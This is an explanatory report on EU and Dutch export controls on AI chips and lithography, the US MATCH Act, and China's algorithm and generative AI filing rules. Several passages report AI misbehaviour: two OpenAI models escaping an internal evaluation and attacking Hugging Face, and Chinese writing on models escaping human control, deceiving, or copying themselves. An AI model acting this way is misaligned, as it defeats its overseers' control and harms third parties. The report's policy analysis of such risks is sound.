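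The EU's threshold is looser than the American one, which starts at a TPP of 4,800. Unlike the EU entry, the American rules also cover some slower chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's A100, a widely used training chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, above the American threshold but below the European one. A European reseller sending A100s to China would still need an American licence, because American rules still apply to the chips after they leave the United States. The H200, with a TPP of nearly 16,000, is well above both thresholds.

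The regulation's worked example contains an error. According to its technical notes, a chip reaches 6,000 with either 750 trillion integer operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations a second at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure does give 6,000, but the 16-bit figure gives only 4,800 and should be 375 trillion. The American rule uses the same 300 trillion example for its own threshold of 4,800, so the drafters seem to have adapted the American example but changed only the 8-bit figure. The binding threshold is the 6,000 in the entry itself.

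The EU requires a licence when an item leaves the EU or passes through it, or when an EU broker arranges its delivery from one foreign country to another. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Frankfurt data centre moves no hardware across a border, so the chip entries do not restrict the rental. The American rule of 19 November 2026 on rented compute could still affect it.

### The 500 series and the November 2026 update

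In the number 3A501, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment, and the 5 for a control that none of the international export control regimes formally adopted. Such entries make up the 500 series. A 0 in place of the 5 would mean the control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Other digits stand for the regimes for missiles, nuclear items, and chemical and biological weapons.

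The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the 2025 update included controls on new technological risks that the regimes could not agree unanimously but EU member states had endorsed. The Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* shows how much of the production process they cover:

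- lithography, etching and deposition equipment, along with masks for the most advanced lithography
- scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and software that extracts a chip's layout
- technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips
- quantum computers and the very cold electronics that support them.

The EU published the next update, Regulation 2026/2288, on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the following day. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB, summarises the changes. Entry 3B501, on chipmaking equipment, gained machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme-ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. Entry 3A501, which includes AI chips, gained further integrated circuits, power switches and devices that measure rotation. The additions focus on chipmaking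 equipment, over which Europe has more influence than it has over finished AI processors. Those processors mostly come from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

The UK introduced parallel entries in 2024. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* compares later changes to the EU and UK lists.

### Brussels writes the list, and governments grant the licences

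The Commission can update the common list by itself, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes. Usually a regime has already agreed on the text. For the 500 series, the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That phrase was probably meant to keep the Commission within its powers, since Wassenaar itself had not adopted the commitments but all its EU members had made them.

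The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object, and the update was published on 14 November. Governments see drafts long before they can object. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that the governments' export-control officials met to discuss the next update in January and April 2026. The Commission announced the result only in September.

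The EU has a common control list, but each of the 27 member states decides on individual exports, so licensing policies can differ. A company applies in the country where it is established, so ASML needs permission from the Dutch government and a German reseller needs it from the German government. The licensing authority considers sanctions, its country's foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. If another member state has refused an essentially identical sale, the authority must consult that state first, but it may still approve the export. The Commission cannot grant a licence or overturn a refusal.

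Article 9 of the dual-use regulation also lets a member state control items that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security, and Article 10 lets another member state require licences on the basis of those controls. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) described the national lists in force in July. The Netherlands listed lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment. Finland listed high-performance circuits such as graphics processors, and Spain's list included chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Unless an entry states otherwise, these controls apply to every destination outside the EU.

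National lists can leave gaps. If only the Netherlands controls a machine, a supplier in another member state can export a similar one without a licence, unless its own government uses Article 10. In *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025), Finland's foreign ministry gave this as a reason for the common EU entries and linked them to the Commission's 2024 White Paper, which had called for more uniform controls. The chip entry closed the gap for AI processors, but older lithography machines remain under Dutch national controls.

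### A licence requirement without a China policy

Neither chip entry names a country. Exporters need permission whether the chips are going to Canada or to China, but they get it in different ways.

EU general authorisations let any exporter ship listed goods to close partners on set conditions, without applying for each sale. The main one, EU001, covers nearly the whole list for Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, the UK and the United States. It includes new entries automatically unless lawmakers exclude them, so it should cover AI chips. EU007 lets companies share controlled software and technology with subsidiaries in certain countries, but not in China. No EU general authorisation covers the ordinary sale of a new AI chip to a Chinese buyer, so the exporter must apply for a licence, as it would for India or the United Arab Emirates.

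American licence requirements apply to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, whereas the EU's general permission, EU001, depends on the destination. A shipment of controlled chips from Rotterdam to a Chinese-owned data centre in Japan could therefore go under EU001, provided the exporter had no reason to suspect a weapons use, while the American rules would require a specific licence. A shipment from Rotterdam to a Chinese-owned data centre in Poland would need no European licence, because the chips would not leave the EU.

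The United States has published how it will judge applications to export chips to China, including a presumption of denial for the fastest chips. The EU has no common presumption for or against approval. An exporter must apply to its national authority, which could refuse or approve every application to export AI chips to China without any change to the regulation.

No figures for European AI-chip licences appear to be public. The Commission reports on dual-use licensing every year, but the data come out after a long delay, and the chip entry was in force for only the last six weeks of 2025. The EU has nothing comparable to the congressional records of American approvals, so although the chip control is in force, it is unclear how authorities apply it. There may also be few cases, since few companies design or make such chips in the EU.

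### Why the old list missed ASML's machines

The best evidence of how a European government uses these powers comes from lithography. ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes two kinds of advanced lithography machine. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and print the finest patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Chipmakers can use them to print patterns almost as fine as those from EUV machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times.

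EUV machines were already on the common list, which controls lithography with any wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. For machines at 193 nanometres and above, the list uses the smallest feature that the machine can print:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and ASML's immersion machines reach 1.35. K is a constant that reflects how hard the chipmaker pushes the process. The older entry, 3B001.f, sets K at 0.35, which gives a minimum feature size of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. That control covers only sizes of 45 nanometres or less, so immersion machines were outside it. The new entry, 3B501.f, sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same machine and puts it within the size limit.

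The new entry has a second condition: it covers a machine only if the machine can align one layer of a pattern with another to within 1.5 nanometres, a measure known as overlay. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors meet this condition, but the older NXT:1980i, at about 1.6 nanometres, narrowly misses it. Chipmakers in China can still make fairly advanced chips on the 1980i, and the common list leaves control of its export to the Dutch government.

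### How Dutch controls on China grew

In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker, reported to be SMIC, ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government granted ASML an export licence. American officials then pressed the government to block the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that they had raised the sale at several meetings and shown Prime Minister Mark Rutte intelligence during his visit to the White House in July 2019. The licence expired that summer, and the government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch did not need a new law to block the sale because EUV machines were already on the control list.

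Immersion machines required new rules. After talks with the United States and Japan in January 2023, the Dutch government announced national controls in March and began applying them on 1 September. They covered the NXT:2000i and newer models and applied to all destinations outside the EU. The rules did not mention China, but few buyers elsewhere had reason to expect a refusal. At the end of 2023, the government partly revoked a licence it had given ASML for two newer models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

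In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over exports of ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i machines to certain advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed American permission to ship them from the Netherlands. On 7 September 2024, the Dutch government extended its own licensing to the two models and took over those decisions. The responsible minister cited security. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances that year. In April 2025, the Dutch government added controls on measuring and inspection equipment.

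The licence requirement did not stop trade with China. In ASML's accounts, China provided 26 per cent of total revenue in 2023 and 36 per cent (about €10.2 billion) in 2024, the first full year after the immersion rules began. Chinese customers had been buying heavily, and ASML was also filling earlier orders. Press reports often give 29 and 41 per cent for the same years, using figures from ASML's results presentations that exclude servicing and cover only machine sales. On that measure, China's share fell to about a third in 2025.

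ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Export controls explain only part of the fall in China's share, because demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere. Many of the machines it sells in China are also older types that need no licence.

### What the MATCH Act would change

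The United States and the Netherlands agree on withholding the most advanced machines from China. They disagree over what ASML may still sell and service there, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, a Reuters story from June 2026. In April, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to resolve the disagreement on US terms. The bill would push allied governments to keep more equipment from Chinese firms, making it harder for them to produce AI chips.

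The proposed U.S. limits target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The limits would also affect Japan's Tokyo Electron.

Lithography machines depend on regular maintenance, spare parts and software. A ban on new sales leaves Chinese factories with the machines they have, but without servicing, the output of those machines would decline. An early version would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it. Faisal writes that the company would instead need American permission. American officials would then decide whether ASML's Dutch engineers could repair machines exported to China under a Dutch licence.

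IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The estimate dates from October and assumes a ban on both sales and servicing. The loss would be smaller if US authorities allowed substantial servicing.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the possibility that the United States would take control of decisions affecting Dutch national security. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told reporters in Washington in June that parts of the bill suggested this might happen. He said cooperation by force was undesirable. It was the second Dutch cabinet visit over the bill in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The government was still willing to work more closely with Washington while it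 fought the bill. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed a declaration making the Netherlands a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

The Dutch government's language hardened in the autumn. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" while appearing with President Macron in Paris.

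The Dutch parliament made a different argument in a letter to American lawmakers, warning that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The argument resembles the case for selling Nvidia chips to China. Supporters of the MATCH Act can reply that China is trying to replace ASML anyway, and that every immersion machine sold or repaired helps it make AI chips in the meantime. As with chips, the strength of these arguments depends largely on how quickly China could build its own machines.

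### Where the bill stands

Congress is close to passing three export-control measures aimed at China. In July, lawmakers moved to put them into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to pass than it would be alone.

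Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the bills on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measures. The other two bills deal with finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

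In the first week of December, both chambers still had to vote on the final text of the package, and the president had to sign it. Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was making another urgent trip to Washington and called it a last-minute effort. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* reported that the cabinet had also taken its campaign to Brussels. The EU can support the Dutch diplomatically, but it has no licensing power over ASML to bargain with.

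### European judgement or American pressure?

The order of events supports the view that Europe acts under American pressure. The Dutch government approved an EUV sale in 2018 and reversed course after American officials intervened. It announced the immersion controls weeks after talks in Washington, and it took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i only after the United States had claimed that authority. The EU entries came later. *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) notes that they bring the EU closer to the United States, which had already introduced many of the same controls. The American example left in the chip entry also fits this view.

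The United States also gave other countries an incentive to match its rules. In September 2024 it introduced controls on quantum computers, gate-all-around transistor technology and other items that later appeared in the EU's 500 series. Countries that adopted equivalent controls could receive these items from the United States without individual licences. This offer could have influenced when European governments adopted the list, even if they had good security reasons for adopting it.

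The content of the rules better supports the other view, because the EU did not simply copy American policy. It set a higher chip threshold than the American 4,800 and left out the density test. Its rules name no country, while the American rules cover Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Every member state had to accept the 500 series, including governments with far less at stake with Washington than the Dutch. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls the update a shift in export-control policy. For the first time, the EU used the common list for a large group of controls that the international regimes had not adopted.

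Both accounts can be right about different parts of the policy. American pressure best explains when the Dutch acted against China and which machines they restricted first, but it explains much less about why they stopped where they did. The Netherlands withheld EUV machines, required licences for immersion machines, and then resisted three American demands at once: to end more sales of older machines, to limit servicing, and to give Washington the final say. Refusing those demands puts the government at odds with its main security partner, so its objections are unlikely to be only for show. But the objections also protect the country's most valuable technology company, and a government's security judgement is hard to separate from its commercial interest when both favour the same sales. The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, does not settle the matter either,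 because American officials were involved there too.

If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government will have 150 days to restrict sales that it has spent most of 2026 defending. If it refuses, the United States may be able to restrict them itself. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, and the United States has already cited American parts and technology as grounds for requiring licences for Dutch machines. Shipments of immersion machines to China could therefore fall whether or not the Dutch agree, and ASML's sales figures would not show which government was responsible.

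## What do China's algorithm and AI service filings examine?

Chinese regulators check AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two procedures. Algorithm filing records a description of the software. Generative AI filing, for chatbots, image generators and similar services, also examines what the model produces. Training compute triggers neither procedure, whereas the EU imposes duties at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house does not have to make either filing.

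### Which services have to file

Both procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning they can influence what many people think or move them to act together. The rules set no minimum number of users. A 2018 regulation on security assessments gives examples, including forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreams, and also covers other services that let the public express views or could mobilise the public. A chatbot open to anyone easily fits that description, though software that looks for cracks in machine parts probably does not.

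The filing requirement comes from rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC and three other agencies issued before ChatGPT existed. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from Stanford University, shows that the rules define these algorithms broadly, to include software that ranks search results, personalises a news feed, assigns orders to delivery drivers or generates content.

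A second regulation, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), took effect in January 2023 and covers synthetic text, voices, faces and scenes. It extends the filing requirement to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service. The third, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has been in force since 15 August 2023. Its Article 17 requires generative services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules.

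### Algorithm filing, step by step

A provider has ten working days from the start of its service to file through an online system. The provider gives its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish about the algorithm.

The national or provincial internet office then has 30 working days to decide. Under Article 25, it grants the filing if the materials are complete and refuses it, with reasons, if they are not. A successful provider receives a number and must display it on its website or app with a link to the published information. The provider must report later changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

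On paper the filing system is a register, because the filing deadline falls after launch and the decision depends on whether the documents are complete. Article 28 gives officials a stronger power, letting them assess an algorithm's security themselves and set a deadline for correcting problems. A provider that fails to file first receives a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine, roughly $14,000, is trivial for a large technology company, so suspension is the more serious penalty.

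### Generative AI filing, step by step

The CAC based a second filing on the 2023 measures' requirement for a security assessment, though the measures themselves do not describe one. This filing examines much more than algorithm filing does, and a public chatbot usually goes through both.

The provider applies to the internet office of its home province. It submits an application form, a security assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the model, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. Services that complete the process appear on a public list.

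Applications that only call a model already on the list can go through a shorter process called registration, which local internet offices handle without a national decision. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its app through a programming interface would normally register. The app must show users the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

A technical document tells providers what the security assessment should contain: TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A recommended national standard with the same general structure, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks under five headings:

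- content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism or obscenity (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaks of business secrets (5)
- infringement of individuals' rights, including privacy and reputation (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields with high safety needs, such as medicine (2).

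Providers write their own questions on these risks and test the model on a sample of those questions. They can run the tests themselves or hire an outside assessor.

| Test material | Minimum size | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refusals in a sample of 300 or more |
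| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refusals in a sample of 300 or more |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | No separate pass mark |

The third test exists because a model could pass the second by refusing every question. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A provider therefore cannot block all political questions and must instead get the model to discuss politics within official limits, which is harder than filtering by keyword.

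The 2,000 general questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks under the first two headings, or 850 in total, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The document recommends updating the general and refusal questions at least once a month and the keywords at least once a week. Once the service is running, the provider has to check what users type and should suspend anyone who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

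Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must take a sample and drop the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or unhealthy. The provider also cannot train on information that the state blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The content rules therefore cover training, although officials normally examine compliance only when the company seeks to offer a service.

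The 2023 measures set no deadline for this filing. Beijing's internet office says one-to-one guidance cut its average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by February 2026, more than anywhere else in China, and filing may take longer in other provinces. Two months is a noticeable delay for a company whose competitors release new models several times a year.

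### How many services have filed

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting the 2025 additions from the 435 registrations leaves 105 at the end of 2024. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the regulator's counts of filings for earlier years.

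| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filings rose by about 37 a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations have grown faster, with 224 new registrations in September and October compared with 133 new filings. More companies are now building on models that have already passed a security assessment, so many products can rely on the assessment of one large model.

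The notice counts only the services that passed. It leaves out those that the CAC refused or sent back for changes and those that developers abandoned before filing, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The 1,245 filings are also not a count of independently trained models, since one company can file several services and many services start from the same open model.

### No duty depends on training compute

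Article 23 of the 2022 rules tells regulators to grade providers by their influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. DigiChina's full translation mentions no FLOP total, parameter count or computing cluster size, and neither do the deep synthesis rules or the 2023 measures.

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP and let its own engineers use it to write software and design new models without ever filing. A company that offers a public chatbot has to go through the full procedure even if its model has only one billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^21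 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The exemption is less clear for a developer that sells only to other businesses. Article 22 counts a company as a provider if it supplies generative AI through a programming interface, but Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public. Under the 2024 requirements, a service offered to the public can use another company's foundation model only if that model has already been filed, so a developer that wants such customers has a good commercial reason to file even if the measures don't cover it.

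Publishing a model's weights raises a similar difficulty, because the measures regulate services and do not mention open weights. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* quotes the planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, on open models of around a trillion parameters from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and on more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models. A developer that also runs a chatbot in China has to file the chatbot, but the procedure does not cover someone who downloads the weights in Brazil and changes the model.

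Officials have some access to information about training. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Article 7 requires lawful sources for data and foundation models, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Neither article requires developers to announce a large training run, report its compute or wait for permission to begin.

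Under the 2024 requirements, providers must assess how secure their supply of chips is for training and running the service, with emphasis on whether it is continuous and stable. TC260 added this clause after an October 2023 draft, while the United States was tightening its chip controls. The clause addresses the risk that a foreign government could cut off the hardware, regardless of how much hardware is involved.

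The CAC also gets involved later than the EU, which can learn of a large model while it is still in training. The CAC examines the finished service that people will use, so it can see how the service answers a question about Tiananmen Square or a request for medical advice, which it could not learn from a compute figure. But it may learn nothing about a dangerous model during the months when only the developer's staff and software have access to it.

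### How officials steer data centres

Other parts of the Chinese government know a good deal about large computing clusters because companies need their approval for land, electricity and funding. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads this work.

China's main computing programme is called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". In 2022 the government approved eight national computing hubs, some near the big coastal cities and others in inland regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are cheaper. The programme encourages companies to put work that can tolerate a delay in the west. Model training suits this well because no user is waiting for an answer. Guidelines from late 2023 set targets for the hubs to receive more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and for new data centres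 there to get over 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources.

Data centres also face energy rules. Planners rate a data centre by its power usage effectiveness, the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by its computers. At a ratio of 1.2, cooling and other overheads use 0.2 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. A 2024 action plan set a ceiling of 1.25 for new large data centres and 1.2 for those in the national hubs.

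Under rules that the NDRC revised in 2023, projects that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year generally need an energy review before construction. That averages about 570 kilowatts, enough to run around 400 advanced training chips with their servers and cooling. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 400 chips rated at 16,000 TPP would need about two years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so any newly built data centre that could finish such a run in a few months would be well above the review threshold. Energy officials ask about electricity rather than models, but they probably have a better list of China's potential frontier training sites than the CAC does.

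Public money also affects where compute goes and who gets it. Alongside *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Caixin reported that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in a group of projects and that state lenders had paid out 800 billion yuan under a programme focused on areas such as the digital economy and AI. Local governments give smaller firms vouchers for rented computing. Officials can attach conditions to this support, including a preference for Chinese chips.

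*China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the government standards body TC260 was also planning guidelines on AI acceleration chips and "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with a large model already installed. The stated purpose was to make key AI software and hardware more secure.

China could turn these planning powers into oversight of training more easily than most countries. It already reviews the sites, and state-owned companies run the electricity grid and many of the data centres. Requiring operators to report any customer using more than a certain number of chips would add little paperwork. But no such rule exists, and the planning system has so far instead promoted building more compute and using it more fully.

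### Frontier risk in laws and standards

Frontier risk here means severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a system that its developers cannot control. Chinese documents have discussed such risks since at least 2024. Under the general provisions of the 2024 requirements, providers are to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons.

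That clause is considerably weaker because it is in Chapter 4, while the assessment a provider submits has to cover Chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 listed risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. A tester could count a question about making a nerve agent under terrorism, but the document does not require such a question. A provider could meet every numerical target in the table above without measuring whether its model can plan a cyberattack.

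An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis in national law for stricter rules later, but it creates no new test for developers and does not define a category of frontier model.

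China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes the dangers more fully. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and the second in September 2025. The second version covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, use and scale, which could eventually lead to capability tests. However, the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

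China is also issuing more AI standards. In August 2026 the industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards and said that several cities were trying out ethics reviews (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The total covers the whole sector, from factory software to robots, so it is poor evidence of how much attention frontier safety gets.

### The promised AI law

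China still has no comprehensive law on AI. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation department, promised to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" one. Caixin reported that Wang also wanted faster legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, plus safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing rules leave out.

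Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under relaxed rules. The NDRC apparently wants to tighten safety duties while lowering the cost of complying.

Wang referred to the year's AI safety incidents worldwide and called on countries to develop standards together and warn one another of vulnerabilities, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). The timing partly reflected the summer's events, especially the escape of two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. But the justice minister had already spoken in March of faster work on AI legislation, and the NDRC's spokesman repeated the pledge on 31 July. Wang gave no date for a draft and no indication that it would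 include a compute threshold.

Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, printed a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, such systems might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website kept the passage in an extract it ran on 27 November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

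Officials read Party journals, which do not make law, to learn which opinions are acceptable, so the essay makes it easier for a ministry to propose rules on loss of control. Qing Yuan calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. Zhong Yan (2026) had asked for the same system in the same words in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack that Qiushi's website published in July. The November essay describes a graver danger than the commentary did, without proposing a stronger response.

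Qing Yuan also spends a lot of the essay criticising unilateral export controls, arguing that countries should choose their own regulatory models, and suggesting that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not propose licensing large training runs or testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

### Strict control or a missing safety check?

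China enforces its filing requirements for public services. App stores must check that deep synthesis products have completed their assessment and filing, and can reject or remove those that have not. Regulators can suspend a service or block a foreign one. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. An American developer faces nothing similar before launching a chatbot. This evidence supports the description of Chinese oversight as strict.

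Some of that strictness could help against catastrophic risks. Nearly all of China's leading laboratories run public chatbots, so the CAC deals with them regularly and has leverage over their business. A company that can make its model refuse 95 per cent of forbidden questions can use similar methods for questions about pathogens. The regulator could add such questions to its tests without waiting for a new law. It does not publish its tests of individual models, so it may already do this.

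The public tests are poorly suited to assessing dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer, and users of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. A pass mark of 90 per cent is workable for offensive or inaccurate text, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it would make little sense for instructions to build a biological weapon. Question banks also examine single answers, whereas the most worrying recent incidents involved models that took many steps on their own with software tools.

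The Hugging Face attack helps test the two views. If a Chinese laboratory had run the same internal evaluation, it would not have had to make a generative AI filing for the one model that was still unreleased. The other model might have been filed as a chatbot, but the published requirements include no check of whether a model can break out of a test environment. China could have punished the break-in afterwards under cybersecurity law, as most countries could.

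The two views are compatible because they concern different harms. The CAC closely controls the output of public AI services, while China's published rules leave catastrophic risk largely unexamined. The claim about catastrophic risk is less certain, since Chinese officials can question a company informally and outsiders would rarely hear of it. It would also need revising if the promised law required developers to report incidents during internal testing. The NDRC's call for companies to disclose safety incidents suggests the law might do so, but Wang did not say whether disclosure would apply before a model's public release.

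## How does China respond when foreign chips are withheld, and what does it withhold?

Chinese law sets no limit on the size of a training run, but American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy for one. The Chinese government has responded by steering companies towards domestic chips, even when the United States allows sales of American ones. It also restricts exports of materials that foreign manufacturers need. In October 2025 it stopped a Dutch chipmaker's Chinese factories from shipping their products, and car plants in North America cut production within weeks.

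### How large is the gap in computing power?

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Horinger has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment, and they expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The main problem is a shortage of chips, rather than of land or electricity, and the chips Huawei has do less work for each unit of electricity.

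The size of a country's largest sites is weak evidence of its total computing power, since it can spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Estimates of chip production are better evidence, and they also show a wide gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, which makes fewer and slower chips.

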